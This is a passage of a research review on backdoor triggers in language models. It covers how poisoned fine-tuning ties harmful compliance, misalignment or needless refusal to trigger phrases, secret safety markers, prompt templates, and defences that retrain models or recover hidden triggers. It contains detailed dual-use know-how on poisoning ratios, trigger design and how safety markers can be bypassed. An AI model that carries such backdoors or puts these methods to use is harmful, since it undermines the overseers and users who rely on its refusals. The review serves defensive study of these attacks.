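| "James" alone | 42.7 |
| "Bond" alone | 40.8 |
| Both names, one word between them | 74.3 |
| Both names, two words between them | 50.0 |
| Both names, three words between them | 45.1 |
| Both names, twenty words between them | 43.7 |

The model also made mistakes without the trigger, giving the wrong label about 20% of the time when it saw an unrelated pair of names. Compared with that baseline, "James" alone added 23 percentage points and "Bond" alone added 21. If these effects were only additive, the full trigger would produce the wrong label about 64% of the time, but it did so almost 87% of the time. Putting three words between the names removed nearly all the added effect of having both, and reversing their order also made the trigger much less effective. The model had therefore learned something about the phrase as a whole, not only about its two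 parts.

The researchers also tried "Jim" for "James" and, separately, "Bind" for "Bond", which is similar in spelling but not in meaning. Both changes weakened the trigger but left a noticeable effect, which the researchers attribute to the words' similar internal representations. However, the effect could also come from the original name that each altered phrase keeps, since either name alone works more than 40% of the time.

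An older study found that synonyms of a trigger word can also work. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained a very small sentiment classifier with the trigger "Give your honest opinion", which worked at least 99.98% of the time on four sets of reviews. When "truthful" or "sincere" replaced "honest", the success rate stayed above 93%, and with "candid" it ranged from 67% to 96%. The other three words of the trigger didn't change, so the model might have reacted to those. Trying a word that fits the sentence but means something else, such as "brief", would have helped test this.

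They put another trigger, "tell me seriously", at the end of the training reviews and moved it to the beginning in tests. The trigger's success rate fell from 99% to 68% on the reviews most like the training data, and from 85% to 23% on Yelp reviews. Moving the phrase does not change its meaning, so the classifier must also have learned something about its position.

### Triggers that were never in the training data

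All these attacks repeated a fixed string, so training hardly required the models to learn its meaning. Sivapiromrat and colleagues instead trained with several triggers that had similar internal representations, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land" alongside "James Bond". With the most similar group of triggers, "James" alone worked 70.9% of the time, up from 42.7%. "James" and "Bond" with twenty words between them worked 86.4% of the time, up from 43.7%. Training on varied triggers made the model react to more variations of the trigger, but not necessarily to its meaning.

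The fish recipes in *Conditional misalignment* go further. The researchers wrote recipes for thousands of different dishes and put a poisonous ingredient in a recipe only if the dish contained fish or seafood. There was no fixed trigger string. What the poisoned examples had in common was their subject. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. With a reference to the sea added, the same questions sometimes did produce them:

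| Addition to the question | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Making money "in the maritime industry" | 4.3 |
| A "seafood" dinner party with historical figures | 1.4 |
| Boredom on "a fishing trip" | 8.7 |

The rates are low, but the maritime question is especially informative because it is not about food and does not mention fish. It is close to the case in the second row of the first table, where the prompt has a related meaning but lacks the distinctive word. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a reproduction in which Qwen3-14B also gave harmful advice when prompts mentioned sea-related topics. These models had learned to associate harmful advice with a subject, and kinds of questions that were absent from training could trigger it.

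What a model already associates with a string can also affect whether it learns that string as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues told copies of Qwen3-8B to answer only in a particular language, then had them continue lists of numbers for users with particular names. The lists contained no words, but a model trained on them could still pick up the language, an effect known as subliminal learning. When the names suited the languages, such as Pierre for French and Carlos for Spanish, one model learned all five pairings in all three runs, though its Swahili answers were only repetitive text that the language classifier recognised. With five common American names, it learned only German and French. The training task was otherwise the same, so the model's existing associations with the names must have helped.

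### Whether the model needs clean examples

Contrasting examples can keep a behaviour tied to its trigger, as refusals did in Souly and colleagues' work. To test whether models need such examples, Saxena trained three models only on harmful medical advice with the trigger. The models gave misaligned replies 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with the trigger and at most 1.0% of the time without it. Saxena concludes that the trigger is enough to confine the behaviour and that clean examples play no role.

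Clarke and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers, all written for a user named Michael by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. After training on these alone, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the Michael lists alone had no such effect, so adding the ordinary lists had created a backdoor rather than diluting the attack.

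The figures below are for Qwen models in both studies:

| Experiment | Clean examples | With trigger (%) | Without trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena, medical advice | None | 22.8 | 0.0 |
| Saxena, medical advice | Full benign set | 18.5 | 0.5 |
| Clarke and colleagues, German | None | 0 | 0 |
| Clarke and colleagues, German | 100,000 | 72 | 0 |
| Clarke and colleagues, gaming the criteria | None | 6.7 | 3–6 |
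| Clarke and colleagues, gaming the criteria | 80% of the data | 15.7 | 4.5 |

The studies measured different effects of clean data. Saxena claims that the behaviour stayed rare without the trigger even when there were no clean examples (last column). Clarke and colleagues found that the behaviour became common only after they added clean examples (second-to-last column). Without the trigger, it was rare in their experiments too, whatever the mixture. The results would conflict only if Saxena's meant that clean data never matters, or if Clarke and colleagues' meant that a backdoor always needs it.

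Neither generalisation is right. In Saxena's own experiments with financial advice, clean examples helped confine the behaviour. Without the trigger, Qwen gave misaligned replies 16.25% of the time after training on harmful examples alone, but only 2.5% when 20% of the training data was benign. For Gemma, the rate fell from 6.25% to zero. Clarke and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4b could learn the German trigger from poisoned examples alone if there were at least 50,000 of them, and it still never answered in German without the trigger, much as Saxena would predict.

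Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data was necessary for the backdoor in one case but not the other because of what the model learns to associate with the unusual behaviour. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so the model could associate the behaviour with either. The task is a much larger part of each example, and associating the behaviour with it requires a smaller change to the model. The behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which makes the trigger a better predictor of the behaviour than the task.

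They express this in a simple regression model:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

L is the share of the behaviour that carries over to an ordinary question containing the trigger. There are p poisoned and n clean examples, and q measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c, measured in examples, represent how hard it is for the model to associate the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. c is high when the trigger is only a name.

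Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, L is about 76%. The measured rates were 0% and 72%, but because the constants are illustrative, the direction of the change matters more than the close match.

The same formula can fit Saxena's result. The instruction about tags is longer than a name and changes how every answer begins and ends, so a model might link harmful answers to it about as easily as to the medical task. If we set both constants to 50 and use Saxena's 1,247 harmful examples with no clean ones, L is about 49%. A prominent trigger could therefore work without clean examples. This is only a possible explanation, because no one has measured these constants for Saxena's models. The formula still cannot explain why Gemma learned the name from a large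 enough number of poisoned examples alone.

The kind of clean example also matters. In the experiment on gaming the criteria, the rate of gaming under the training prompt was 15.7% when the clean examples were similar tasks, 9.7% when they were general instructions and 6.0% when they were school mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% for poisoned examples alone. For the German lists, general instructions could not replace the clean lists at all. Removing the name from all the training examples also eliminated the effect, even in mixtures that had previously produced German answers more than 90% of the time.

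Saxena trained the models on medical questions but tested them on general ones, such as what they would do as a world ruler. A low rate of bad answers to the general questions without the tags does not show that the models would give good medical advice without them. The models could have learned to give bad medical advice in any format and bad general advice only with the tags.

This might explain an earlier result that seems to contradict Saxena's. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 answers in the persona of Hitler, all with a distinctive formatting instruction as the trigger. Clarke and colleagues recount that the persona also appeared without the trigger when the model was trained on those answers alone, but appeared only with the trigger when the data included 3,000 benign examples. The training questions were about personal matters such as a favourite composer, and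 one of the test questions was about the model's name. These topics are much closer to each other than medical advice is to ruling the world, so a model that had linked the persona to the type of question would show it in the test too.

### What follows for refusal

In a triggered attack on refusal, the poisoned training prompts and the test prompts are all harmful requests. A model that learned to associate compliance with the type of request instead of the trigger would comply with harmful requests in general. The refusals in the training data therefore matter more here than clean examples did in Saxena's tests. Souly and colleagues' model refused 100% of harmful requests without the trigger, but it had been trained both to comply with triggered requests and to refuse untriggered ones. Saxena's results give no reason to expect the same precision without that contrast.

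Most attacks teach a trigger with a fixed string, but safety tuning teaches refusal with harmful requests that vary in wording, as the fish recipes did, and share no fixed string. If a model can learn a subject from varied recipes, it can presumably learn something equally general from varied harmful requests. Souly and colleagues' model was trained on poisoned examples that all contained the same three words, so little in its training would have pushed it to learn anything broader.

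However, harmful requests also tend to share topics and vocabulary, and a model can learn to refuse based on those instead of the harm. Using general instructions as the harmless examples does little to separate these cues from harm, for the same reason that mathematics problems made poor clean examples for Clarke and colleagues. This could explain why Xue and colleagues reduced false refusals with harmless examples that closely resembled the harmful ones. The same model might learn to refuse based on crude cues from one dataset and on something closer to harm from another, even if the harmful examples in both were identical.

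## Does refusal taught with a safety marker hold without it?

Defenders can also use triggers. A company that sells fine-tuning can train a model to refuse harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret string, called the safety marker. The company then adds the marker to every prompt, aiming to keep the model refusing even after a customer's fine-tuning attack. Because this training pairs the marker with refusal, leaving the marker out tests how much refusal depends on it.

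Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced this defence in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*. The conference version, *BackdoorAlign*, reports a fuller set of tests.

### Eleven marked refusals

The attack in their main experiment consists of 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The provider adds 11 safety examples, which are harmful requests with refusals, one from each of 11 categories of harm. In these examples only, a marker of 150 random tokens comes before the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

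loss = Σ −log P(harmful answer | system prompt, request) + Σ −log P(refusal | marker + system prompt, request)

The first sum runs over the 100 harmful examples and trains the model to comply with unmarked harmful requests. The second runs over the 11 safety examples and trains it to refuse marked ones. Without the marker, the two sums would train the model to respond in opposite ways to very similar prompts. After training, the provider adds the marker to every prompt, and customers never see it.

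Wang and colleagues tested the models on 275 other harmful requests from the same 11 categories. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 29 refusal phrases. GPT-4 also graded each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful), and the table gives the average grade in brackets.

| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat: attack success (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
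| Before the attack | 3.27 (1.11) | 5.45 (1.25) |
| Attack, no defence | 94.91 (4.68) | 75.64 (4.86) |
| Attack, 11 unmarked safety examples | 34.91 (2.49) | 60.00 (4.55) |
| Attack, 11 marked safety examples | 3.64 (1.22) | 14.91 (1.73) |

The paper's headline claim is that the marked defence reduces attack success on GPT-3.5 Turbo by 75% compared with the unmarked defence, from 60.00% to 14.91%, or 45 percentage points. Compared with no defence, the reduction is 80%. On Llama, the marked defence brought the rate almost back to its pre-attack level.

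The phrase counts understate the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo. With no defence, about 24% of its replies contained a refusal phrase, but their average grade of 4.86 means that fewer than 5% can have received a 1 or a 2. Many replies must therefore have contained a listed phrase and still been harmful, which is plausible because the list includes "OpenAI" and "Hello!". With the unmarked examples, 40% of replies counted as refusals, but at most 15% can have received a 1 or a 2. The unmarked defence therefore helped this model even less than its success rate suggests, and the marker made a larger difference.

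### Leaving the marker out

Wang and colleagues also tested both defended Llama models with and without the marker in the prompt:

| Safety examples in training | Attack success with marker (%) | Attack success without marker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 33.09 | 34.91 |
| Marked | 3.64 | 26.18 |

The marker, a string of 150 random tokens, lowered attack success by 22.5 points in the model trained with it and by 1.8 points in the model that had never seen it. Random tokens therefore do little by themselves to make a model more cautious. The difference of about 21 points is good evidence that the first model learned to react to the string.

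But the rate without the marker is also far below the undefended model's 94.91%. In the training data, all 100 unmarked examples showed compliance, and all 11 refusals came with the marker. The defended model still complied with only about a quarter of unmarked requests, whereas a model that had learned to refuse only when the marker was present would have complied with nearly all of them. The defence lowered attack success by 91 points with the marker and by 69 points without it, so about three quarters of the reduction remained without the marker.

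The marked examples even seem to have protected the model slightly better on unmarked prompts than the unmarked examples did (26.18% against 34.91%). The gap is only 24 requests and appears to come from one training run of each kind, so it may be due to chance.

A later study produced a much sharper difference between responses with and without a marker. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models to refuse harmful requests when the system prompt contained a marker, using 200 marked and 200 unmarked examples. All four models showed the refusal behaviour 100% of the time with the marker and 0% to 2% of the time without it. In the paper's example, the model declines to design an app for evading speed cameras when the marker is present but complies when it is absent.

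If that example is typical, the models refused almost nothing without the marker after this training, although all four had been through ordinary safety tuning. A provider that forgot to add the marker would then be running an unsafe model.

The two studies used different models and test requests, but the amount of contrast in the training data probably explains much of the difference in their results. With 200 examples on each side, the marker predicts refusal very well, whereas 11 refusals can also just weaken the attack in general. *Backdoor4Good* reports that 10 to 20 marked examples were enough to make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refuse almost perfectly with the marker. It does not report how these models behaved without the marker after so few examples, so we can't tell when ordinary refusals disappear.

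### Which markers and examples work

Wang and colleagues tried markers from 10 to 250 tokens long, with five random strings at each length. Attack success fell steadily as the markers got longer, then levelled off at about 150 tokens. In *Backdoor4Good*, markers of 5 tokens worked nearly as well as markers of 30 in most cases. It used 200 marked examples by default, compared with Wang and colleagues' 11, so saturation may again have hidden differences between strings.

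The kind of marker made a smaller difference. Random tokens gave an attack success rate of 3.64%, compared with 7.64% for Llama 2's standard safety prompt and 7.27% for a safety prompt that GPT-4 wrote. Wang and colleagues suggest that random tokens are easier to learn because they are so unlike ordinary text. But the difference is only 10 or 11 requests out of 275, about twice the standard error before allowing for variation between training runs. The result does establish that a marker doesn't need to mean anything, since random tokens worked at least as well as a prompt asking the model to be safe.

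The choice of safety examples mattered more than the kind of marker:

| Source of the 11 marked examples | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| One from each category of the benchmark | 3.64 |
| Random selection from the benchmark | 7.64 |
| Questions written by an attacked Llama model | 20.73 |

The string was the same in all three cases, so a simple account of the marker as a string that switches refusal on doesn't easily explain this result. The model must also have learned something from the requests that came with the marker. The test requests came from the same benchmark as the examples in the first two rows, so similar wording or subjects may have helped. The generated questions could also have been worse examples of harmful requests.

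Without a marker, the provider needed about 27 times as many safety examples to get almost the same protection. Attack success was 33.09% with 100 unmarked examples, 9.82% with 200 and 4.73% with 300. The marker's advantage also shrank when the customer's data included ordinary tasks. With 1,000 dialogue summaries alongside the 100 harmful examples, attack success was 72.00% with no defence, 22.55% with unmarked safety examples and 10.55% with marked ones.

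### A new reaction or an old one recovered

The model may have learned a new reaction to a string. The two defences used the same 11 requests and the same refusals, so the marker alone accounts for the difference between 34.91% and 3.64%. Or the marker may bring back refusals that the model learned in its original safety tuning. Eleven examples seem far too few to teach a model what is harmful across 11 categories, from malware to financial advice.

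Wang and colleagues favour the second reading. They argue that the model easily learns to refuse marked harmful requests because it already links harmful requests to refusal. It has never linked harmless requests to refusal, so adding the marker to them does not make the model refuse.

Results on harmless requests show that the marker does not simply make the model refuse. All 11 marked training examples in the main experiment ended in a refusal, so a model that refused every marked request would have fitted them perfectly. Yet the defended Llama model, tested with the marker, scored 6.25 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, compared with 6.02 for the undefended model. It also summarised dialogues nearly as well as a model without the defence.

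*Safe Transformer* (2026) builds a simple switch, an explicit "safety bit", into the model. Its training data pairs each of 9,000 prompts from a general instruction dataset with a helpful answer under one bit setting and a stock refusal under the other. The model therefore learns to refuse whenever the bit is set to refusal, whatever the request. A separate step judges whether the prompt is safe and sets the bit. Wang and colleagues' marker has no such step, so the attacked model itself must still be separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

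The result with random selection also makes it unlikely that the marked examples had to teach the model each kind of harm separately. The provider's pool contained five questions from each category, so a random draw of 11 would miss three or four categories on average. If the marker had not worked in the missing categories, the attack would have succeeded on roughly 30% of the test requests, but it succeeded on 7.64%. The paper does not list which categories this draw included.

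So the model seems to combine the marker with some existing way of telling requests apart. It is still unclear how that distinction became linked to refusal. Lee and colleagues found that models can separate harmful from harmless prompts quite well before any safety tuning, so 11 examples might be enough to create a new link to refusal without restoring an old one.

The most direct test would be to repeat the experiment on two copies of a model, only one of them safety-tuned, using the same harmful examples and marked refusals for both. If the marker produced refusals only in the safety-tuned copy, it would be recovering something from the earlier tuning. If it worked equally well in both, the 11 examples would have been enough to teach refusal on their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their method works on a model without safety tuning.

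An even better version would limit the original safety tuning to some categories of harm. If the marker works by recovering refusal learned in that tuning, it should restore refusal mainly in those categories, even if the marked examples came from other categories.

Neither test would show what kind of refusal the marker had restored. If the original tuning had tied refusal to the typical wording of harmful requests, the marker would bring back that same refusal. To check this, researchers would have to add the marker to harmless requests that look harmful and to harmful requests that look harmless. MT-Bench questions and dialogue summaries are too easy to tell apart from harmful requests for this check.

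### The limits of a secret string

The marker protects a model only while the provider controls both training and prompts. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that the method is therefore a poor fit for open-weight models, because anyone running the model can leave the marker out.

Later training can also weaken the model's reaction to the marker. In *Backdoor4Good*, further fine-tuning on general instructions mostly preserved the markers' effects, but fine-tuning on code weakened some of them, and the safety marker was among the more fragile in certain models. The models tended to stop reacting to the marker rather than behave erratically.

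Li, Wang and Li (2025) reported in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* that an attack with its own trigger overcame the safety-marker defence on all three models they tested.

### Prompt templates as accidental markers

Training can unintentionally tie refusal, or its loss, to a particular string. Chat models receive each request inside a prompt template, fixed text that shows where the user's message begins and ends and may include a system prompt. The template is the same in every conversation, so fine-tuning can easily tie new behaviour to it.

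Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless school mathematics problems and varied the prompt template in training and testing. The table shows the share of 400 harmful requests whose responses GPT-4 graded most harmful, averaged over three training runs. The Alpaca template adds a short generic introduction to the request, and the safety template adds Llama 2's standard safety prompt.

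| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with plain template (%) | Tested with Alpaca template (%) | Tested with safety template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Plain | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
| Safety | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

In every column, the model was least safe when the test template matched the one used in training. The template had become a weak trigger for compliance, even though the training data contained no harmful requests. Fine-tuning with the safety prompt raised the rate of harmful responses under that prompt from zero to 18.08%, while fine-tuning with the plain template raised it to only 1.08%. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it only when people use the model. This kept most of the improvement in mathematics, with 30.00% of answers correct compared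 with 33.51% when both stages used the safety prompt.

A model fine-tuned with Llama's safety prompt was also noticeably less safe when tested with other safety prompts, including one written for a different family of models. Some of the loss of safety did not depend on the template, since every kind of fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses under the plain template.

The pattern was also less regular in GPT-3.5 Turbo. When tested with the safety prompt, its harmful rate was 27.00% after fine-tuning with that prompt and 4.50% after fine-tuning with the plain template, which agrees with the Llama results. But when tested with the plain template, the model fine-tuned with the safety prompt had a higher harmful rate (36.25%) than the one fine-tuned with the plain template (22.75%).

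Lyu and colleagues' recommendation resembles the marked defence, because in both cases the provider later adds a string that the customer's data lack. But no one trained Lyu and colleagues' model to refuse when the safety prompt was present during this fine-tuning. A mismatch between training and testing does not seem to be enough on its own, since adding 150 unfamiliar random tokens to the prompts of Wang and colleagues' unmarked model lowered attack success by less than two points. A random string needs training of its own, whereas a safety prompt can work through the meaning of its words or its role in earlier training. The comparison is only suggestive, because one experiment used harmful data and the other used mathematics.

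Lyu and colleagues also added 2,483 ordinary refusals to the mathematics data. This nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests similar to those refused in the added data, but helped less on 100 requests that began as a mathematics problem and ended by asking for something harmful. With the plain template in both fine-tuning and testing, the harmful rate on these 100 requests was 4% before fine-tuning, 22% after it, and still 14% with the refusals added. Using the safety prompt only in testing lowered the rate to 5%, even without the added refusals.

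Wang and colleagues drew their test requests from the same benchmark as most of their safety examples, so their safety-marker defence has not been tested against a comparable change in the form of the request. Such a test would show whether the marker restores refusal of harmful requests in unfamiliar forms or only of those that resemble the safety examples.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that a mismatch between templates is not the whole explanation. It studies models that learn from another model's answers to harmless requests. Training inside the chat template made attacks succeed sooner and more often than training without it, and the difference remained when the test format changed. The paper suggests that harmless training in the template overwrites associations between the template's tokens and refusal. If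 so, the template helps produce refusal and is not only a cue for the new behaviour.

### What the template contributes

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the fixed template tokens between the user's request and the model's reply in six safety-tuned models. When a request was harmful, many of the models' attention components attended less to the request and more to these tokens.

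To test whether this affected the decision, they replaced part of the model's internal state for a harmful request with the corresponding state for a harmless one. Replacing the state at the template tokens moved the model's internal signal strongly towards compliance, while replacing it at the request's own tokens had much less effect in most of the models. In a separate test on whole replies, the change at the template tokens made the models comply with many harmful requests whose text had not changed.

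The template is identical for harmful and harmless requests, so a model that refuses one and answers the other must be using information from the request. The template tokens that follow the request can carry this information because the model has already processed the request when it reaches them. The model seems to collect information about harm at these tokens before it replies. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that Llama-3 refused far fewer harmful requests without the closing template tokens, but still more than half.

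Leong and colleagues also found that information about harmfulness is not confined to the template tokens. They trained harmfulness probes on those tokens in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied them to the first 50 tokens of its replies. Probes from the middle layers still separated harmful replies from harmless ones fairly accurately. They then used such probes during generation and strengthened the harmfulness signal whenever a probe detected harm. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the success rates of three jailbreaks from 62–94% to 0–12%. On Llama-3, the success rate of the most effective jailbreak fell from 56.6% to 16.2%.

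Like the refusal direction, these probes come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so they may partly detect an intention to refuse. But a probe that works on both a fixed template and freely written text cannot depend on the template's wording. In these models, refusal usually depends on a particular string, but the information that triggers it comes from the surrounding content.

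## Can further training remove triggered compliance when the trigger is unknown?

A provider that suspects an attack but does not know the trigger can still try re-alignment, which means giving the model more safety tuning. The provider would train the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests and hope that it also refuses harmful requests containing the trigger. It should do so if safety tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful content wherever it appears. If safety tuning teaches refusal only in contexts like those in the training data, the model should keep complying when the trigger is present.

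Failure would tell us less than success. A successful triggered attack leaves a model that already refuses plain harmful requests, so more examples of the same kind teach it very little. When a model trains on example answers, the push on its internal score for the next word of a refusal is:

push = 1 − P(refusal word | request)

Suppose the model opens with a refusal 99% of the time on a plain request and 5% of the time on a triggered one. The training push toward refusal, which is one minus that probability, is 0.01 for the plain request. It would be 0.95 for the triggered request, but the provider has none to train on. Triggered compliance could therefore survive because re-alignment hardly changes the model, whether safety tuning taught refusal of harm or reactions to particular strings. If triggered compliance disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence that refusal is general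 than its survival would be against it.

### What survives ordinary retraining

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2024) studied models with hidden behaviours, such as writing insecure code when a trigger is present. A range of safety training methods failed to remove these behaviours, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). A 2023 study had found that whether such behaviours survive further training depends on the form of the trigger.

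More recent figures support both findings, though for behaviours other than harmful compliance. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes attacks on four models, each trained on general instruction data that was 20% poisoned. The trigger was a rare word, a fixed sentence, a grammatical pattern or GPT-4o's style of rewording an instruction. It made the model either reply rudely or refuse for no reason. Kim and Lee then retrained the attacked models on 128 clean examples. The table shows how often the trigger produced a rude reply on 218 test instructions. The "merged" columns give the results of Kim and Lee's defence, which uses extra triggers.

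| Trigger | Llama2-7B: attacked (%) | Llama2-7B: retrained (%) | Llama2-7B: merged (%) | Qwen3-8B: attacked (%) | Qwen3-8B: retrained (%) | Qwen3-8B: merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5 | 80.3 | 0.9 | 48.6 | 30.7 | 0.5 |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3 | 91.3 | 0.5 | 82.1 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| Grammatical pattern | 96.3 | 94.5 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o's style | 83.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

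Clean retraining almost eliminated the reaction to GPT-4o's style but barely affected the reactions to most other triggers, probably because ordinary instructions sometimes resemble GPT-4o's style but almost never contain the rare trigger word. Llama trained to refuse in response to the style trigger handled only 16.5% of plain instructions correctly, compared with 57.8% for a model trained on clean data. The attacked model was probably refusing many plain instructions as if they contained the trigger. If so, clean examples would also set off the triggered behaviour, and retraining on them would correct it directly.

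Even so, retraining only reduced that model's triggered refusals from 87.0% to 50.5%, so overlap with ordinary text does not guarantee removal. The retraining also included no harmful requests, so these results show how persistent triggers are, but not whether refusal would carry over to such requests.

### Merging an unknown trigger with known ones

Kim and Lee's defence adds four triggers of the defender's own to the poisoned training data. Each appears in 1% of the examples and leads to a fixed string of random words. The aim is for the model to treat the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers as the same kind of thing. The defender then retrains the model on the 128 clean examples, with and without the known triggers, to minimise:

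loss = −log P(normal reply | plain instruction) − 0.1 × log σ(P(normal reply | known trigger) ÷ P(random words | known trigger))

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The second part of the loss falls as the normal reply becomes more probable than the random words.

This retraining never targets the attacker's trigger, yet it cut the rate of rude replies to below 1% for every trigger in the table, and the rate of needless refusals to 3.7% or less. It worked even on the grammatical and style triggers, which share no fixed words with the defender's triggers. If the model had stored each trigger as a separate string, unlearning the known ones should not have affected the unknown one so strongly.

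It is less clear what the triggers share. In a Qwen3-8B model trained on both kinds of trigger, the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's refusals, and the attacker's trigger occasionally produced the defender's random words. Kim and Lee also compared how the triggers shift the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The average overlap between these shifts was 0.25 for rudeness and 0.37 for refusal, versus 0.001 or less for random directions.

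A control weakens this second result. In the rude model attacked with a rare word, the defender's triggers had an overlap of 0.43 with the attacker's, but an unrelated nonsense string had 0.47. The overlap for the defender's triggers was clearly higher than the control's only for the grammatical and style attacks, where the control was a rephrased instruction. For inserted strings, the shared feature may be little more than the presence of something odd in the prompt.

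The results with more triggers are consistent with this. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, defending with four triggers reduced rude replies to almost zero, but after defending with six, the rare word produced rude replies 79% of the time and the fixed sentence 97%. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned to respond specially to anything unusual. That is plausible, but the second stage of training might have failed in that run for another reason.

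In the Llama model that had learned to refuse needlessly, the defence cut the attack success rate from 87.6% to 1.8% but reduced average attention to the trigger, a rare word, only from 0.37 to 0.28. The training seems to have weakened the link between the trigger and the response more than the model's ability to recognise the trigger.

However, the defender's triggers were in the data when the model first learned the attack, so the defence may have created the wider feature that it then removed. An ordinary attack might leave a narrower feature. For the same reason, the method suits a developer with suspicious training data better than someone who has downloaded a finished model.

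### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to recover the trigger string from the model. They assumed the defender knows what the attack does but not what triggers it. In one of their five attacks, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful requests that contained the trigger, each paired with a helpful answer, and 9,000 ordinary instructions. The attacked model complied with 79.39% of harmful requests with the trigger and 14.50% without it. They had added no refusals to the data, so most of the refusals without the trigger probably came from the original safety tuning.

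When the researchers asked the attacked model for its trigger, it could not name it. Training on reversed examples, in which the model reads a reply and writes the prompt that led to it, hardly helped. They then turned to reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The model proposed a string, and the researchers added it to ten harmful requests and gave them to a fixed copy of the attacked model. The reward was:

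reward = (s + s × b) ÷ 2

where s is the share of requests for which the attack worked and b is a bonus, between 0 and 1, for short strings. A string that never works earns nothing, however short it is.

In four of the five attacks, the reward jumped from near zero to a high value. Afterwards, the overlap between the proposed and actual triggers ranged from about 0.54 to 1, where 1 is an exact match. Before reinforcement learning, it was at most 0.008.

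The models could therefore reproduce the trigger, or a large part of it, when it was absent from the prompt. But the reversed examples included poisoned ones, so the models had been trained to write prompts containing the trigger. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that a model can reproduce the trigger after an ordinary attack. A defender who has the poisoned data could also search it directly for the trigger.

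The researchers next added candidate strings to harmful requests, paired those requests with safe answers and retrained the model on them. They compared this with retraining on strings from two less successful recovery methods, and with BEEAR, an earlier defence that works on a model's internal representations instead of looking for the string.

| Further training | Compliance with trigger (%) | Compliance without trigger (%) |
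|---|---|---|
| None | 79.39 | 14.50 |
| Strings proposed after reversed examples only | 71.46 | 19.00 |
| Strings from an automated search | 73.87 | 17.00 |
| Strings proposed after reinforcement learning | 4.74 | 6.50 |
| BEEAR | 18.23 | 15.00 |

The rows with wrongly guessed strings come closest to the re-alignment test. In those rows, the model was trained on safe answers to harmful requests, but triggered compliance fell by only 5 to 8 points. At first sight, this favours the view that refusal holds only in the contexts where it was trained.

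This result calls for caution because the retraining data still contained the original poisoned examples, so the model was relearning the attack at the same time. Compliance without the trigger did not fall either, which means the safe answers had not strengthened refusal even on plain requests, and there was little new refusal to carry over to triggered ones.

The result with the recovered strings may be more informative about the original safety tuning. The retraining data contained about 1,000 safe answers to requests with those strings and 1,000 harmful answers to requests with the real trigger. A model that treated the recovered strings and the real trigger alike and had no prior leaning might be expected to comply about half the time, but this one complied less than 5% of the time. Perhaps the earlier tuning made it easier to restore refusal than to maintain compliance. Another explanation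 is that a slight preference for refusal can become almost complete refusal when a model always gives its most probable answer.

BEEAR lowered triggered compliance by 61 points without finding the trigger string. This partial success is harder to explain if the model only stored a string. The trigger must act through an internal state that training can reach in other ways. BEEAR also increased false refusals, and the model's XSTest score fell from 58.8 to 48.4.

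### Strings that nobody planted

Shen and colleagues found that many natural phrases the attack had never used could make their attacked coding model write insecure code. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report a similar result for refusal in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, where they attacked six models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Most of the models showed no sign of the attack without the trigger, but when it was present they complied even with harmful requests from datasets that the training had not used.

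The researchers then tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of possible triggers on held-out harmful requests. For most models, the planted trigger was among the more effective strings, but many other tokens also worked well. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle.

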